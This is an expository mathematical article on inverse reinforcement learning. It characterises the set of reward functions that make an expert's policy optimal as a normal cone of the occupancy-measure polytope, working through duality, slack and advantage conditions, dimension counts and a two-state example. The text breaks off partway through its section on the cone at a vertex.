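# Normal cones of the occupancy-measure polytope as feasible reward sets in inverse reinforcement learning

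## What is the occupancy polytope of a Markov decision process?

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer who knows the environment watches an expert act in it and tries to infer which rewards would make the expert's behaviour optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies this problem for Markov decision processes and begins by characterising the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set always contains more than one reward function. One of them is the zero reward, which is uninformative because it makes every policy optimal. The shape of the set depends on the shape of the occupancy polytope. Each point in this polytope gives the discounted frequencies with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

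### The process, the forward problem and the inverse problem

A finite Markov decision process models an agent that acts step by step in a random environment. It has a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions. The initial state s_0 is drawn from a distribution μ0. At each step t = 0, 1, 2, …, the agent sees the current state s_t, picks an action a_t and collects a reward r(s_t, a_t). The next state is then drawn from the distribution P(·|s_t, a_t), which depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, strictly between 0 and 1, weights a reward t steps in the future by γ^t.

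A policy π assigns to each state s a probability π(a|s) for each action a. It is deterministic if in every state one action has probability 1. The value of π at s is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the process starts at s and the agent follows π. The return of π averages over the starting state as well:

J(π) = (1−γ) E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ], with s_0 drawn from μ0.

The factor 1−γ makes the weights (1−γ)γ^t sum to 1, so the return is a weighted average of rewards. It does not change the ranking of policies.

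The forward problem, planning, is to find a policy with the highest return for a known r. A standard result is that there is always a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. The inverse problem is to find r given the policy and the same S, A, P, γ and μ0.

Both problems are awkward if the policy π is the variable. A choice in one state changes how often the agent faces the choices in all the others, and *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (Müller and Montúfar, 2022) describes the resulting return as a non-convex rational function of π. A change of variables removes this difficulty.

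### Counting visits

The occupancy measure of a policy is the vector d with one entry for each state-action pair,

d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The entries of the occupancy measure d are non-negative and sum to 1. If the process is stopped after each step with probability 1−γ, then d(s,a) is the probability that (s,a) is the last state-action pair before the stop. Some papers, including *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024), leave out the factor 1−γ, so their occupancy measures sum to 1/(1−γ). This only rescales the polytope, but it changes the constants in formulas, which matters when comparing papers.

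Plenty of probability vectors over state-action pairs are not occupancy measures, because an agent can't spend time in a state without getting there first. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact condition by splitting off the first time step. Take a state s. A visit at time 0 contributes (1−γ)μ0(s) to its total. For a visit at a later time t, the process was in some state s′ at time t−1, the agent took some action a′ there, and the transition led to s. So

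Pr(s_t = s) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) Pr(s_{t−1} = s′, a_{t−1} = a′).

Multiply by (1−γ)γ^t, sum over t ≥ 1, and pull one factor of γ out in front. The sum over time that remains is d(s′,a′) itself, one step earlier. Hence, for every state s,

Σ_a d(s,a) = (1−γ)μ0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′).

The left side counts departures from s, since each visit ends with an action. The right side counts arrivals, which are the starts at s plus the discounted transitions into it.

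These are the flow-conservation constraints. In matrix form they read Md = (1−γ)μ0, where the flow matrix M has one row per state, one column per state-action pair, and entries

M(s′,(s,a)) = 1{s′=s} − γP(s′|s,a).

The indicator 1{s′=s} is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same matrix M. Every column of M sums to 1−γ, so adding up all the equations gives Σ d(s,a) = 1, and no separate normalisation constraint is needed. The occupancy polytope D is the set of all d ≥ 0 with Md = (1−γ)μ0.

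### A two-state example

As an example, suppose an MDP has two states, 1 and 2, and γ = 1/2. Action a always keeps the process in its current state, and action b always switches it to the other one. The process is equally likely to start in either state, so μ0 = (1/2, 1/2). With the state-action pairs ordered 1a, 1b, 2a, 2b, the row of M for state 1 is (1/2, 1, 0, −1/2), the row for state 2 is (0, −1/2, 1/2, 1), and the right-hand side (1−γ)μ0 is (1/4, 1/4).

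There are four deterministic policies. Each takes its name from its action in state 1 followed by its action in state 2.

| Policy | Behaviour | Occupancy measure (1a, 1b, 2a, 2b) |
|---|---|---|
| aa | stays wherever it starts | (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) |
| ab | goes to state 1 and stays | (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) |
| ba | goes to state 2 and stays | (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0) |
| bb | switches at every step | (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) |

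The expert is ba. In its occupancy vector, the pair 1b gets (1−γ) · 1/2 = 1/4, because the process is in state 1 only at time 0, and then only with probability 1/2. The pair 2a gets the remaining 3/4. These values balance in both states. State 1 has departures of 1/4 and arrivals of 1/4, all from starts, because the process never returns there under ba. State 2 has departures of 3/4. Its arrivals are 1/4 from starts, half of 1/4 from state 1 and half of 3/4 from state 2 itself, and 1/4 + 1/8 + 3/8 = 3/4.

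### Reading the policy back

The derivation so far shows that every occupancy measure lies in D. Conversely, every vector in D is the occupancy measure of some policy. The proof is short, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the result to Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes.

Take any d in D and let x(s) = Σ_a d(s,a) be its total at state s. Define

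π(a|s) = d(s,a) / x(s) wherever x(s) > 0,

and choose any probabilities whatever in the states where x(s) = 0. Then d(s,a) = x(s)π(a|s) for every pair, because both sides vanish where x(s) does. Substituting this into the flow-conservation constraints leaves

x(s) = (1−γ)μ0(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P_π(s|s′) x(s′),

where P_π(s|s′) is the probability that one step under π leads from s′ to s. This is a system of |S| linear equations in |S| unknowns. It has exactly one solution, since the identity minus γ times a matrix of transition probabilities is invertible for γ < 1. But the true visit frequencies of π also solve it, by the balance argument above. So x must be those frequencies, and d is the occupancy measure of π.

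Wu and colleagues state the converse too: a policy has occupancy measure d if and only if it agrees with the ratio d(s,a)/x(s) at every state with x(s) > 0. An occupancy measure therefore holds no information about what the agent would do in states it never enters. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call the correspondence between policies and occupancy measures one-to-one, but they get this by fixing a uniform choice in unvisited states. Over all policies it holds only if every policy visits every state, which Müller and Montúfar write down as an explicit assumption. They also note that it is enough for μ0 to be positive everywhere, as it is in the two-state example. (Anyone who looks up the ratio in Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, will find an extra factor 1−γ in it. With that factor the action probabilities would sum to 1−γ, so it is presumably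 a slip.)

Allowing policies with memory does not enlarge D. Mahajan's lecture notes, *Linear programming formulation*, attribute this result to Puterman. The balance argument used only the transition probabilities, not the agent's rule for choosing actions, so it also holds for a policy that depends on the entire past. The policy recovered from the resulting d is memoryless and has the same discounted frequencies.

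D is convex, meaning that the segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Averaging occupancy measures differs from averaging action probabilities. Suppose an agent flips a fair coin before the start and then commits to aa or to ba. Its occupancy measure is the midpoint (1/4, 1/8, 5/8, 0), and the corresponding policy takes b in state 1 with probability (1/8)/(3/8) = 1/3. This probability is 1/3 rather than 1/2 because aa spends twice as much discounted time in state 1 as ba does, so its choices there have twice the weight.

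### Planning as a linear program

To get the return from d, swap the sum over time with the sum over pairs:

J(π) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s,a) = Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) d(s,a) = r·d.

The environment and the policy enter only through d, and the return is linear in it. It is linear in r as well, which is what makes the inverse problem tractable. Planning becomes a linear program, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints:

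maximise r·d subject to Md = (1−γ)μ0 and d ≥ 0.

A solution, once read back, is a policy that is optimal from μ0.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the original has one equation per state, so the dual variable is a function v on states:

minimise (1−γ)μ0·v subject to Mᵀv ≥ r.

Written out for a single pair, the constraint is v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′). In words, v(s) is at least as large as the payoff from taking a now and collecting v from the next state on. The optimal value function v*, which gives the highest achievable value from each state, satisfies all of these constraints, and any other v that satisfies them lies on or above v* in every state. So v* solves the dual whatever μ0 is. Van Roy (2025), in *Linear Programming*, a set of lecture notes, gives every state weight 1 in place of μ0 and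 obtains v* as the only solution. (Kim and colleagues start from the program over v and so call the one over d the dual. The labels are interchangeable.)

One line connects the two programs. For any d in D and any v with Mᵀv ≥ r,

r·d ≤ (Mᵀv)·d = v·(Md) = (1−γ)μ0·v.

The inequality holds because d has no negative entries, and the last step uses flow conservation. Any feasible v therefore gives an upper bound on the return of every policy. When v = v*, an optimal policy attains this bound, since both sides equal the optimal return.

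In the two-state example, let staying in state 2 give reward 1 and everything else give 0, so that r = (0, 0, 1, 0). The returns are then the third coordinates in the table: 1/2 for aa, 0 for ab, 3/4 for ba and 0 for bb. For the dual, staying in state 2 forever has value 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and state 1 is one step with zero reward away from it, so v* = (1, 2). The dual objective is 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 2 = 3/4, which matches the return of ba. The constraints for 1b and 2a, the two pairs that ba visits, hold with equality. The other two have slack, 1/2 at 1a and 3/2 at 2b.

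### Vertices, edges and faces

A polytope is the convex hull of finitely many points, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. Equivalently, it is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities, as D is. A face of a polytope is the set of points where some linear function reaches its maximum over the polytope. The zero function is allowed, so the whole polytope is a face of itself. Faces are named by dimension. A vertex has dimension 0, an edge has dimension 1, and a facet has one dimension less than the polytope (*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, 2024). A linear function on D is a reward, so each face of D is the set of all occupancy measures that are optimal from μ0 for a particular reward.

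The vertices of D are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. Wu and colleagues prove both halves.

Suppose that π is deterministic, with occupancy measure d, and that d lies strictly between two points d₁ and d₂ of D. Then d is a positive weighted average of d₁ and d₂, whose entries are non-negative, so both are zero wherever d is zero. In particular, d₁ gives no weight to actions that π does not take or states that π never reaches. The policy recovered from d₁ therefore agrees with π at every state to which d₁ gives positive weight, so d₁ is the occupancy measure of π, which is d. The same argument shows that d₂ = d. So d does not lie strictly between any two other points of D, which means that it is a vertex.

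Conversely, each vertex is the only maximiser of some reward. That reward has a deterministic optimal policy, whose occupancy measure is also a maximiser and so must be that vertex.

Counting non-zero entries also shows why vertices correspond to deterministic policies. Mahajan's notes use the fact that a vertex of a linear program's feasible region has at most as many positive entries as there are equations, here |S|. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one positive entry, so each has exactly one, and the policy is deterministic because it takes only one action in each state. When some states go unvisited, several deterministic policies can share a vertex, as Mifrani and Noll note for finite-horizon processes in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025).

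D lies in a space with |S||A| coordinates. The |S| flow equations are independent, so each removes one dimension, and D has dimension |S|(|A|−1), as Karwowski and colleagues state. Their picture of a process with two states and two actions is a two-dimensional figure in a four-dimensional space, and so is the example here.

Müller and Montúfar showed in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) that D has the same arrangement of faces as the set of policies if every policy visits every state. An edge therefore joins two vertices exactly when their policies differ in a single state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) establishes the same rule for processes whose objective is a long-run average instead of a discounted sum.

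In the running example, the polytope is a quadrilateral with corners, in order, aa, ba, bb and ab. If we plot only the two switching frequencies d(1b) and d(2b), these corners are at (0, 0), (1/4, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1/4). They form a kite, which is symmetric because the two states are interchangeable. On each side, one of the four entries of d is zero. The expert ba is on both the side that runs to aa, where d(2b) = 0, and the side that runs to bb, where d(1a) = 0.

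Under the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) from above, only ba is optimal. The reward (0, 0, 0, −1), which penalises leaving state 2, gives aa and ba a return of 0 each, ab −1/4 and bb −1/2, so the whole side from aa to ba is optimal. Under the zero reward, the whole kite is optimal. The normal cone of D at ba is the set of all rewards that make the expert optimal, so it contains all three.

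## Which rewards make the expert's policy optimal?

Let d_E be the expert's occupancy measure. The expert is optimal from μ0 under a reward r if no policy has a higher return. Returns have the form r·d, and d ranges over the polytope D, so the condition is r·d_E ≥ r·d for every d in D. The rewards that meet it form the normal cone of D at d_E:

N(d_E) = { r : r·d_E ≥ r·d for every d in D }.

A reward makes the expert's policy optimal exactly when it lies in the normal cone of D at the expert's occupancy measure, because the two conditions are the same inequality. The definition of the cone requires this inequality to hold for each of the infinitely many points of D, so the remaining task is to find a description of the cone that a computer can use.

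In convex geometry, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define the normal cone at a point x in a convex set as the set of all vectors h with h·(x′ − x) ≤ 0 for every x′ in the set. Such a vector makes a right or obtuse angle with every direction that leads from x into the set. The normal cone is a cone because multiplying a feasible reward by a non-negative number leaves it feasible. It is also convex because if d_E has the highest return under r and under r′, it also has the highest return under r + r′. Constant rewards, positive or negative, belong to every normal cone of the occupancy-measure polytope because the entries of d sum to 1, so every policy gets the same return.

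Since the scale of a feasible reward is arbitrary, Kim and colleagues fix it by requiring the entries of r to be non-negative and to sum to 1. Their feasible reward set is the part of the normal cone that lies in this simplex. Any reward can be moved into the simplex without changing which policies are optimal, by adding a large enough constant to make every entry positive and then dividing by the sum of the entries. The simplex excludes the zero reward, but it contains the uniform reward, with every entry equal to 1/(|S||A|), which is just as uninformative.

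### One inequality per deterministic policy

Every point of D is a weighted average of vertices, and the return is linear in d. So if no vertex has a higher return than d_E, no other point does either, and it is enough to compare the expert with the deterministic policies. These comparisons give the vertex form of the cone, which has at most mⁿ inequalities for n states and m actions.

In the running example, the expert ba has d_E = (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0). Taking the difference between this vector and each of the other three vertices, and multiplying by 4 to clear the fractions, gives

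- against aa: 2r(1a) ≤ r(1b) + r(2a)
- against bb: 2r(2b) ≤ 3r(2a) − r(1b)
- against ab: 3r(1a) + r(2b) ≤ r(1b) + 3r(2a).

Three inequalities are easy to check, but the list grows very fast with the number of states. The gridworld in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's experiments is small for the field, with 36 cells and four actions, yet it has 4³⁶ deterministic policies, or about 4.7 × 10²¹.

### Two descriptions with a value function

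The linear program for planning and its dual lead to two much shorter descriptions. Both use an auxiliary function v on the states.

The zero-gap form is: r is in N(d_E) if and only if some v satisfies

Mᵀv ≥ r and (1−γ)μ0·v = r·d_E.

The slack form is: r is in N(d_E) if and only if

r = Mᵀv − u

for some v and some vector u ≥ 0 that is zero on every state-action pair to which the expert gives positive frequency.

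The proof goes round in a circle, from optimality to the zero-gap form, from there to the slack form, and back to optimality.

Suppose the expert is optimal from μ0 under r, and let v* be the optimal value function for r. Since v* solves the dual program, Mᵀv* ≥ r and (1−γ)μ0·v* equals the highest return. The expert attains that return, so (1−γ)μ0·v* = r·d_E, and the zero-gap form holds with v = v*.

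Now suppose that v satisfies the zero-gap form, and let u = Mᵀv − r, which has no negative entries. Flow conservation gives

u·d_E = v·(Md_E) − r·d_E = (1−γ)μ0·v − r·d_E = 0.

The left side is a sum of non-negative terms u(s,a)d_E(s,a). Since the sum is zero, every term must be zero, so u(s,a) = 0 wherever d_E(s,a) > 0. This property, called complementary slackness in linear programming, gives the slack form.

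Finally, suppose that r = Mᵀv − u with u as described. For any d in D, the return is r·d = (1−γ)μ0·v − u·d. For the expert the last term vanishes. Subtracting one return from the other leaves

r·d_E − r·d = u·d ≥ 0,

so the expert is optimal, and the circle closes.

This last identity expresses the difference in return between the expert and any other policy as a sum of slacks, weighted by the other policy's visit frequencies. Each pair (s,a) contributes u(s,a) times the frequency with which that policy visits it, so pairs with zero slack contribute nothing. The identity still holds if some entries of u are negative, provided that u·d_E = 0, but then a policy that visits the pairs with negative entries often enough can outperform the expert.

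### Testing a reward

With the zero-gap form, testing whether r is in the cone is a linear feasibility problem. In the gridworld, for a given r and d_E, the problem has 36 unknowns (the values v), 144 inequalities and one equation. A solver either finds a suitable v or establishes that none exists. Given a suitable v, anyone can confirm by matrix multiplication that the expert is optimal, without solving a planning problem.

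The reward r = (0, 0, 1, 0), which is 1 for staying in state 2, passes the test with its optimal value function v = (1, 2), and the slack vector is u = (1/2, 0, 0, 3/2). The identity gives the expert a lead of 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 over aa, 1/2 · 3/2 = 3/4 over bb, and 3/4 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 3/2 = 3/4 over ab. These leads match the differences between the policies' returns.

If r fails the test, the suboptimality gap measures by how much. Kim and colleagues define the gap of an occupancy measure as the highest achievable return minus its own return. The expert's gap is the minimum of (1−γ)μ0·v − r·d_E over all v satisfying Mᵀv ≥ r, and the normal cone is the set of rewards for which this gap is zero. Allowing a small positive gap gives the set of rewards for which the expert is nearly optimal, which a later section covers.

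The two forms can also be used when r is unknown. With d_E fixed, their constraints are linear in r and v together, so a linear program can search the whole cone for a reward with some further property. The vertex form allows the same search in principle, but its 4.7 × 10²¹ constraints make it impractical.

### What the two parts of the slack form mean

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive their version of the slack form from the fact that a polyhedron's normal cone at a point consists of all combinations of the normals of the constraints that hold with equality there, with signs restricted for inequality constraints. The flow-conservation constraints are equations, so they hold with equality at every point of D, and their normals (the rows of M) can have coefficients of either sign. They contribute the term Mᵀv, which a later section connects with potential-based shaping. The constraint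 d(s,a) ≥ 0 holds with equality only where the expert's frequency is zero. Its outward normal is −1 at the pair (s,a) and 0 elsewhere, and its coefficient, u(s,a), must be non-negative.

In other words, lowering the reward of something the expert never does cannot make the expert suboptimal.

Their theorem generalises the slack form by adding terms for regularisation and safety constraints. To separate the regulariser from the normal cone, they assume Slater's condition, which requires the feasible set to have a point in its relative interior. The proof above doesn't need this assumption for an ordinary Markov decision process.

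In a process with a single state, M is a row whose entries all equal 1−γ, so Mᵀv is a constant reward. If the expert always takes action 1, the slack form gives action 1 that constant and gives every other action the constant minus a non-negative number. The cone is therefore the set of rewards for which action 1's reward is at least as high as any other action's.

The opposite extreme is an expert who visits every state and takes every action in each state with positive probability. Then d_E has no zero entries, so u must be zero everywhere. The expert is therefore exactly optimal only under the rewards Mᵀv, which give all policies the same return.

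### Values and advantages

If the expert is deterministic and visits every state, the slack form determines v and u completely, and both are familiar quantities.

Let π(s) be the expert's action in state s. The pair (s, π(s)) has positive frequency, so its slack is zero, and that entry of r = Mᵀv − u becomes

v(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, π(s)) v(s′).

This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, in which the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The system has one equation per state and exactly one solution, so v is the expert's value function under r.

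For any other action a in s, rearranging the corresponding entry gives

−u(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s).

The right side is the return from taking a once in s and then following the expert's policy, minus the return from following that policy from the start. This difference is called the advantage of a in s. The condition u ≥ 0 therefore means that no action has a positive advantage, so the expert can't gain by deviating once.

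This expert is also optimal from every state, not just from μ0. Any v with Mᵀv ≥ r is at least v* in every state. Here v is also the value of a policy, so it can't exceed v* anywhere, and the two are equal. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021) proves a similar result for costs instead of rewards. It shows that if the expert is optimal, the function v in any solution of the paper's dual program is the optimal value function. A footnote adds the condition that every state has positive starting probability. Otherwise, v can differ from the optimal value function in states where the process never starts. A later section covers experts who leave some states unvisited.

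### From mⁿ inequalities to n(m−1)

Since v is the solution of a linear system in the rewards the expert collects, each advantage is a linear function of r. The cone is then

{ r : the advantage of a in s is at most 0, for every state s and every action a ≠ π(s) }.

There are n(m−1) such inequalities. In the gridworld an agent has a 90% chance of reaching the cell it aims for and a 10% chance of ending up in a random neighbouring cell, so every policy eventually visits every cell. For any deterministic expert there, the 4.7 × 10²¹ comparisons reduce to 36 · 3 = 108. To test a reward, one solves 36 linear equations for v and checks 108 signs. (The expert in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's own experiments is entropy-regularised, which changes the set of feasible rewards. Only the size of their gridworld matters here.)

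The other inequalities are redundant because of the identity r·d_E − r·d = u·d. The comparison with a vertex d requires u·d ≥ 0, and u·d is a sum of the n(m−1) slacks, weighted by the non-negative d(s,a). If the slacks are non-negative, every comparison holds.

Only the comparisons with policies that differ from the expert in a single state matter. Suppose a policy takes a instead of π(s) in s and copies the expert everywhere else. The expert visits s, and this policy behaves identically until it first reaches s, so it visits s too. It therefore uses (s,a) with positive frequency, and every other pair it uses has zero slack, so its comparison with the expert reduces to u(s,a) ≥ 0. There are n(m−1) such policies, one for each choice of state and alternative action.

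No inequality in the list can be dropped. For any function v and any non-negative slacks u for the actions the expert does not take, r = Mᵀv − u is a feasible reward with exactly that v and those slacks. Making one slack negative and keeping everything else fixed gives a reward that violates only the corresponding inequality, so each inequality excludes some reward that the others allow. The freedom to choose v and u separately also determines the dimension of the cone, which the next section calculates.

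### The cone in the two-state example

For the expert ba, the value of state 2 is v(2) = 2r(2a), because the process stays there and collects r(2a) at every step. From state 1 the expert collects r(1b) and moves to state 2, so v(1) = r(1b) + r(2a). Setting the two remaining advantages to be at most zero gives

r(1a) + v(1)/2 ≤ v(1) and r(2b) + v(1)/2 ≤ v(2),

and substituting the values gives

2r(1a) ≤ r(1b) + r(2a) and 2r(2b) ≤ 3r(2a) − r(1b).

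These are the comparisons with aa and bb, the two corners of the kite next to ba. The comparison with the opposite corner, ab, is missing because it is redundant. Since ab has frequency 3/4 at 1a and 1/4 at 2b, the expert's lead over it is

(3/4)u(1a) + (1/4)u(2b),

which is non-negative whenever both slacks are. In terms of the corners themselves, the lead over ab is 3/2 times the lead over aa plus 1/2 times the lead over bb. A reward that makes ba at least as good as its two neighbours can't make ab better than ba.

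The inequality for state 2 contains r(1b) with a negative sign, so a large reward for taking action b in state 1 can make the expert suboptimal, even though the expert takes that action. For example, r = (0, 1, 0, 0) rewards only the switch from state 1 to state 2. The expert makes this switch at most once, while the policy bb returns to state 1 and makes it repeatedly. The expert's policy ba has a return of 1/4, and bb has a return of 1/2. The slack at 2b is −1/2, which violates the inequality.

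If staying in state 2 also has reward 1, the reward vector is (0, x, 1, 0), where x is the reward for switching from state 1 to state 2. The two inequalities become x ≥ −1 and x ≤ 3. An agent in state 1 does better to stay there when x < −1, and an agent in state 2 does better to go back and repeat the switch when x > 3. At x = 3, the policies ba and bb both have return 3/2.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

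Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the state-only rewards R(s) that make the expert's policy optimal. These rewards form the intersection of the normal cone with the subspace of rewards that don't depend on the action. The characterisation follows from the advantage inequalities in a few lines.

Let P_a be the matrix whose row s is the distribution P(·|s,a), and let P_π be the matrix whose row s is the distribution under the expert's action. The expert's value function is then v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, with I the identity matrix. In state s, the expert's action is worth R(s) plus γ times the expected next value under P_π, and action a is worth R(s) plus γ times the expected next value under P_a. The term R(s) appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing by γ leaves

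(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Ng and Russell rename the actions so that the expert takes action a₁ in every state, and P_π becomes P_{a₁}. Their condition requires the expert's action to lead to next states whose expected value is at least as high as under any other action. The action affects the return only through the next state, because the immediate reward does not depend on the action. The condition describes optimality from every state. For an expert who visits every state, this is the same as optimality from μ0, so the slice agrees exactly with the normal cone.

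In the example, a state-only reward has the form (R(1), R(1), R(2), R(2)), and both of the cone's inequalities reduce to R(1) ≤ R(2). This is plausible for an expert who goes to state 2 and stays there. The original condition gives the same answer, since (I − γP_π)⁻¹R = (R(1) + R(2), 2R(2)), and the second entry is at least as large as the first exactly when R(1) ≤ R(2).

Other restrictions work the same way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if an observer allows only rewards from some class, the feasible rewards are the intersection of that class with the unrestricted feasible set, provided the class contains a reward under which the expert is optimal. Their gridworld experiments use two classes of state-only rewards, one with a free parameter for each of the 36 cells and the other with one for each of the 20 boundary cells.

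One can also enlarge the class and let the reward r̄(s,a,s′) depend on the next state. Its expectation over s′ is an ordinary reward r(s,a) with the same returns, so r̄ makes the expert optimal exactly when its expectation lies in the normal cone. This adds ambiguity of a trivial sort, since shifting reward from one possible next state to another without changing the expectation has no effect on any policy's return. (The shifts that leave every expectation unchanged form a space of dimension nm(n−1). The n(nm−1) in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's appendix is presumably a slip: a reward on triples has n²m coordinates, and the expectation retains nm of them.)

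### How the feasible set came to be a normal cone

Ng and Russell worked from Bellman's equations for a known deterministic policy. The derivation through occupancy measures comes instead from inverse linear programming, which means finding objectives that make a given feasible point optimal under a set of linear constraints. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of duality and complementary slackness for such problems to Ahuja and Orlin. Iyengar and Kang then extended the idea to conic programs, and Pauwels and co-authors applied it to deterministic control in continuous time, with occupancy measures as the variables. When planning is written as a linear program over D, inverse reinforcement learning is an inverse linear program with the constraints that define D, the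 feasible point d_E and the unknown objective r.

Kamoutsi and colleagues (2021) make this explicit for Markov decision processes whose cost function is a weighted average of known basis costs. Their dual program, up to a constant factor and a change of sign from costs to rewards, minimises the total slack u·d_E jointly over the weights and v, subject to u ≥ 0. If the expert is optimal for the true cost, the minimum is zero, and the weights that attain it are exactly those that make the expert optimal.

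They distinguish this program from Ng and Russell's, which rests on dynamic programming. To use Ng and Russell's inequality, the observer must know the expert's transition matrix, and the inequality assumes that the expert takes a single action in each state. The duality version requires only d_E from the expert, so the policy may randomise or depend on the whole past. The later work in continuous spaces keeps this generality and replaces the vectors r and v with sufficiently smooth functions, which makes the linear program infinite-dimensional. It also adds a linear normalisation to exclude trivial solutions such as the zero cost.

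In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used convex analysis to describe the feasible reward set in terms of the normal cone, with additional terms for regularisation and constraints. Kim and colleagues stated explicitly in 2026 that, without those terms, the set is the intersection of the normal cone at d_E and the simplex.

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues), an earlier paper with the same first author, defines the set as the rewards for which d_E solves the planning program, with every entry of the reward between −1 and 1. The paper uses the linear form to choose among feasible rewards, for example by picking the one that maximises the gap in return between the expert and an inferior policy, such as the uniformly random policy. It also adds people's comparisons between pairs of trajectories as further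 linear constraints.

In the two-state example, the uniformly random policy has frequency 1/4 at every pair, so the expert's lead over it is −r(1a)/4 + r(2a)/2 − r(2b)/4. The largest lead within the box is 1, and every reward (−1, x, 1, −1) with x between −1 and 1 attains it and lies in the cone. The expert and the random policy use the pair 1b equally often, so x does not affect the lead, and maximizing the lead still selects a segment of rewards.

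## How much of reward space does each policy occupy?

For n states and m actions, a reward is a vector with nm entries. The normal cone of a deterministic expert has all nm dimensions, so a random reward lands in it with positive probability. That probability is tiny for large processes, because reward space is divided among the cones of mⁿ deterministic policies. An expert who mixes actions has a cone of lower dimension, and a random reward lands there with probability zero.

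### Counting dimensions

We assume in this section that every state is reachable. (Unreachable states add dimensions to the lineality space, as a later section explains.) The uniformly random policy then visits every state-action pair, so all entries of its occupancy measure d are positive. If Mx = 0, then for small ε the vector d + εx still satisfies flow conservation and has no negative entries, so it lies in D. Hence D extends from d in every direction x with Mx = 0, and its dimension is nm minus the rank of M.

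The matrix M has rank n. If Mᵀv = 0, then v(s) = γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state-action pair (s,a). At a state where |v| is largest, this gives |v(s)| ≤ γ|v(s)|, so v = 0. The rows of M are therefore linearly independent, and D has dimension n(m−1), as stated earlier.

The lineality space of the cone consists of the rewards r for which both r and −r are in N(d_E). Under such a reward, no policy does better or worse than the expert, so all policies have the same return. Then r is perpendicular to every x with Mx = 0, so it lies in the row space of M and r = Mᵀv for some v. Conversely, the previous section showed that every reward of this form gives all policies the same return. So every normal cone of D has the same lineality space, and its dimension is n.

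Now suppose that d_E lies on a face of dimension k but not on any smaller face. The directions along the face are the vectors x with Mx = 0 that are zero wherever d_E is. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, prove the corresponding statement for processes that eventually stop, with possibly infinite state spaces. This includes discounted processes if discounting is treated as stopping after each step with probability 1−γ.

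From d_E, one can move slightly either way along each of these k directions within the polytope. If the return increased one way, the expert would not be optimal, so a feasible reward must be perpendicular to all k directions. The cone therefore has at most nm − k dimensions. It has exactly that many because, by the slack form, it contains all rewards Mᵀv and, for each pair (s,a) that the expert never uses, the vector −e(s,a), which is −1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere. Together, these vectors span everything perpendicular to the face.

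The cone at a face of dimension k therefore has dimension nm − k. It has the full nm dimensions at a vertex and nm − 1 on an edge. In the relative interior of D, where k = n(m−1), the cone is just the n-dimensional lineality space.

For a stochastic expert who visits every state, the face is the occupancy polytope of the process without the unused actions. So k is the number of actions the expert takes in each state minus one, summed over states, and does not depend on the probabilities of those actions. In the 36-cell gridworld with four actions, reward space has 144 dimensions. An expert who mixes two actions in ten cells and is deterministic elsewhere has k = 10, so its cone has dimension 144 − 10 = 134.

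In the two-state example, suppose the expert mixes a and b in state 1 and takes a in state 2. Its occupancy measure is on the side of the kite from aa to ba, and its cone is

2r(1a) = r(1b) + r(2a) and 2r(2b) ≤ 3r(2a) − r(1b).

These are the inequalities for ba, except that the first is now an equality, so the cone has three dimensions instead of four. The expert must be indifferent between staying in state 1 and leaving it, whether it leaves with probability 1% or 99%.

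Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau also show that an occupancy measure on a face of dimension k is a mixture of at most k+1 deterministic policies. But the number of policies in a given mixture doesn't determine k. The even mixture of aa and bb uses two policies, but it has frequency 1/4 at every state-action pair and lies inside the kite. It has the same occupancy measure as the uniformly random policy, and so the same two-dimensional cone.

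### The cone at a vertex

If a deterministic expert visits every state, its cone in slack form is the lineality space plus all non-negative combinations of the n(m−1) rays −e(s,a), one for each action the expert does not take in each state.

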